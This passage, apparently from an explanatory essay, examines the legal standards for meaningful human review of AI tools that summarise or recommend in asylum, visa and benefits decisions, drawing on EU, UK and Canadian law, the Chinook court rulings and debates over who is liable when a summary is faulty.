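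The Act allows more automation than the EU does. For most personal data, an organisation may let software make significant decisions if it tells people and lets them comment, get a person to intervene and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as Reyes's medical records. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* points out that asylum interviews are full of such data, because applicants talk about their race, religion, politics and sexual orientation. In these cases, a lot depends on what counts as "meaningful" human involvement.

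The ICO's guidance on AI, written for the earlier law, expects a reviewer to have the authority and competence to reject the software's recommendation. The reviewer should also weigh the recommendation against all the available data and not apply it as a matter of routine. A caseworker who approves 80 recommendations a day would fail this test. The test is harder to apply to someone who decides from a summary and never opens the file, because they haven't considered all the data but also have no recommendation to approve or reject.

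Some rules require less of the reviewer. ECGI's *Regulating for “humans-in-the-loop”* (2022), a post by the law professor Talia Gillis, describes a Washington state law on facial recognition that requires "meaningful human review". The reviewer essentially needs only the authority to change the decision, so someone with that authority but no time to consider the case would qualify.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal agencies, requires a person to make the final decision when the impact is high (level 3 or 4 out of 4). The overseas visitor visa system is at level 2, so the requirement doesn't apply to it. The directive doesn't cover Chinook at all.

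Gillis objects that many of these rules require a person to decide but are written to assess the algorithm as if it decided alone. With two colleagues, she shows in a formal model that the best algorithm for making decisions alone may be a bad one for advising a person. For example, removing a protected characteristic such as race from the algorithm's inputs can leave disparities unchanged or widen them if the person who reads the output is biased. She wants regulators to test the person and the algorithm together.

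Chiodo and colleagues think the EU's rules also bring people in too late. They interpret European guidance as accepting endpoint action, where a person makes one real choice at the end. In their view, the lenders in the SCHUFA case formally had such a choice, but the arrangement had reverted to trivial monitoring. They would prefer the law to require several exchanges between person and software, so the person can rule out an irrelevant factor, such as religion, before it affects the result.

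### The EU's human-oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies even when a person makes the decision. It covers "high-risk" systems, including software for assessing who is eligible for public benefits and software that helps authorities examine asylum and visa applications. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The Article mentions this bias particularly for systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions.

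A developer might avoid this duty by arguing that its summary tool isn't high-risk. The Act exempts software that poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a preparatory task, unless the software profiles people. A dispute over whether a summary is preparatory would again be about whether it evaluates the person or only reports the evidence.

It is also unclear what it means to override a summary, since rejecting one doesn't show the reviewer what it left out. For oversight to be effective, the reviewer would need easy access to the file and enough time to use it.

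The duty was due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for these uses because technical standards and national enforcement bodies weren't ready. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) says the delay also covers systems used in employment, education and credit assessment, but warns organisations not to mistake it for a general pause in regulation.

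Systems already in use on that date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits agency that introduces a summary tool in November 2027 could have almost three more years to comply. A bank that introduces a credit-scoring system that month might never have to comply if it makes no significant design changes.

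### The Canadian rulings on Chinook

Canadian courts have had to decide whether officers or software refused visa applications. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reviews five Federal Court rulings. In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man argued that Canada's immigration department had used AI, through its Chinook software, to refuse him a work permit. The court found on the evidence that a visa officer, not software, had made the decision. It added that the use of AI doesn't determine whether a decision is reasonable.

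A court therefore examines whether the officer's reasons justify the result, and a general complaint about Chinook is not enough. In *Raja* (2023), the applicant lost because he had no evidence that the tool had made the officer overlook anything important.

Other applicants won without having to prove anything about the software. In *Safarian* (2023), the officer's notes were mostly stock phrases that seemed to come from Chinook. The judge accepted that stock phrases can be proper but found the reasoning illogical. In *Khosravi* (2023), the officer had barely responded to a detailed study plan. The same judge did not find that Chinook had caused this, but said that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application, which comes closest to the problem with summaries.

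The applicants in *Mehrara* (2024) made the most thorough challenge to Chinook, submitting a 1,105-page statement from an immigration lawyer as expert evidence. They argued that the tool had restricted the officer's discretion and made the process unfair. They also complained that the court's record lacked the officer's working notes, any risk flags and the spreadsheet itself. The judge overturned the refusals because the officer had doubted that the study plan made sense without addressing the evidence that it did. The judge found no sufficient link between this error and Chinook, and considered the missing material unnecessary for deciding the case.

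Courts presume that an officer considered all the evidence unless something suggests otherwise. Otchengco's *Examining the Role of Chinook in Immigration Decision-Making* reports that, under that ruling, using Chinook doesn't remove this presumption. But the judge warned that the result could be different in other cases, especially where officers had seen risk flags, and said that routinely deleting the tool's output "may not reflect best practice".

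Applicants have to show that the tool affected the decision, but by then IRCC has deleted the best evidence. Successful applicants could compare the officer's reasons with the documents they had submitted, which works only if the reasons are visibly thin.

AI could make such gaps harder to see. According to Parallel Parliament, the Home Office said in December 2025 that it was working on an assistant to help asylum caseworkers draft decision letters. A letter that drew on a faulty summary could give fluent, detailed reasons that matched the summary but failed to address what the applicant had said.

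### The legal opinion on the UK's asylum tools

The UK government says that officials decide asylum claims. In a series of answers on Parallel Parliament, the minister said that AI does not make decisions on asylum applications and that the tools "do not, and cannot, replace any part of the decision-making process".

Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion by three barristers, largely accepts that officials decide. From what the barristers know, officials do not seem to be delegating the decision to software. Their argument depends on the official being the decision-maker, because an official who decides an asylum claim has a legal duty to consider everything relevant. They argue that an AI tool's processing of a fact does not meet this duty if the official hasn't considered the fact.

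If a summary leaves out a relevant fact and the official relies on it instead of the transcript, the official has failed in that duty and a court could overturn the decision. A court could also overturn the decision if the summary contained a false statement that affected the result. But the barristers see no problem if the official properly considers the whole transcript.

The dispute is therefore mostly about what officials do in practice. The barristers agree that the tools legally "cannot" replace part of the decision, but they seriously doubt the claim that the tools "do not". They find it hard to see how the tools could save time if officials had to check everything against the original, although a summary might help officials read faster.

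Applicants don't know there is a summary to challenge. The Home Office said in response to an information request that it would not tell them because the tool is only an additional aid and officials must still review the full transcript. The barristers think not telling applicants is likely to be unlawful, because fairness requires the Home Office to tell them that it uses AI and to give them the summary, especially since applicants are well placed to correct an account of their own interview.

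The opinion also cites the Tameside duty, which requires a public body to make reasonable inquiries before it acts. The barristers think the Home Office should have assessed how often the tools are wrong, whether they make decisions worse, whether they are biased, and whether something simpler would work. For example, software could list the paragraphs in which an applicant describes torture, without generating any new text, so the official would read the applicant's own words.

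They also suggest that AI might be more appropriate for assessing claims where the applicant clearly qualifies, and cite Canada's immigration system. So lawyers who object to summaries could still accept a larger role for software in some decisions, presumably because a quick approval is much less risky for a refugee than an unnoticed omission from a summary.

The opinion is advice that a campaign group commissioned, not a ruling, and it mostly describes risks. The barristers wrote it before the full rollout, when they could find no clear guidance requiring officials to consider all the original material. The minister has since told Parliament that officials must do so. But summaries have since failed checks more often than in the pilot, which strengthens the concern about accuracy.

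Under the government's own AI Playbook, departments should keep meaningful human control. Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office confirmed in 2026 that it had not followed the Playbook's principles for these tools, and referred to the pilots in its explanation. The barristers doubt that the Playbook as a whole is legally binding, so applicants probably can't win a case on this failure alone.

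### Who is responsible for a decision based on a faulty summary?

Suppose Reyes's caseworker reads the summary carefully, applies the legal test correctly and refuses the claim. The decision is still wrong, because the summary left out the surgeon's remark about sitting.

Reyes doesn't need to show that anyone was careless. The agency is responsible for the decision, and a court can order a new one if it finds that the agency overlooked important evidence. Data protection law also requires the agency to keep her personal data accurate. By the barristers' reasoning, an inaccurate summary would breach that requirement whatever the caseworker did afterwards.

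The caseworker is in a weaker position. If the rules require caseworkers to read the whole file, every omission they miss is also a breach of the rules. Nobody could read 300 pages in six minutes, so the rule would mainly determine who gets blamed. Managers could cite it after each mistake and leave the software and the targets unchanged.

Chiodo and colleagues illustrate this with the first recorded death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, in March 2018. Uber's test car had been driving itself for 19 minutes with an employee at the wheel. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but kept misclassifying her, and it warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver was looking down, allegedly at a phone. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the driver bore criminal and civil liability, while Uber avoided it despite its flawed technology and poor safety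 culture.

A caseworker who reads a summary attentively has a much better defence than a driver who was looking away. But the driver got a warning, though a late one, while the caseworker gets no warning that a summary is faulty.

Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) notes in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that officials may also follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. Reyes's caseworker could say that the summary didn't mention sitting, and the software's designers could say that they relied on the caseworker to read the file. Chiodo and colleagues call this a "two-way deferral of responsibility".

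The design of the arrangement affects how easily anyone can tell who made a decision and what caused a mistake. When a caseworker makes one decision from a finished summary, it is easy to identify who decided, but the caseworker knows very little about how the summary was produced. If the caseworker and the software exchange many questions and answers, more of the process is visible, but it is harder to tell which exchange caused a mistake. Chiodo and colleagues consider this trade-off unavoidable.

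Good records would help in either case. The barristers want an audit trail of each step, to show that officials haven't skipped the original evidence. If the agency also kept every summary, an investigator could tell whether the software left out the surgeon's remark or the caseworker read it and ignored it. But a log could make the caseworker a scapegoat if it showed that they spent six minutes on Reyes's claim and not that the agency allowed only six, so an investigator would also need the targets and staffing records.

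For cases where nobody can trace the cause, Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British cases about workers who developed a deadly cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. No one could prove whose asbestos was responsible, so in 2006 the House of Lords made each employer pay in proportion to its share of the exposure. Parliament soon made each employer liable for the full amount. Shares would be much harder to calculate for a software supplier, an agency and a caseworker, because they contribute in different ways, with no common measure like years of exposure. Reyes also mainly needs a new decision and her missed payments, which the agency can provide without working out anyone's share.

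Chiodo and colleagues don't want an individual to bear total liability unless that person acted maliciously or with serious negligence. By that standard, a caseworker who relied on the summary because the agency's targets left no time to read the file should not take the blame alone, and the agency would have to be accountable for those targets.
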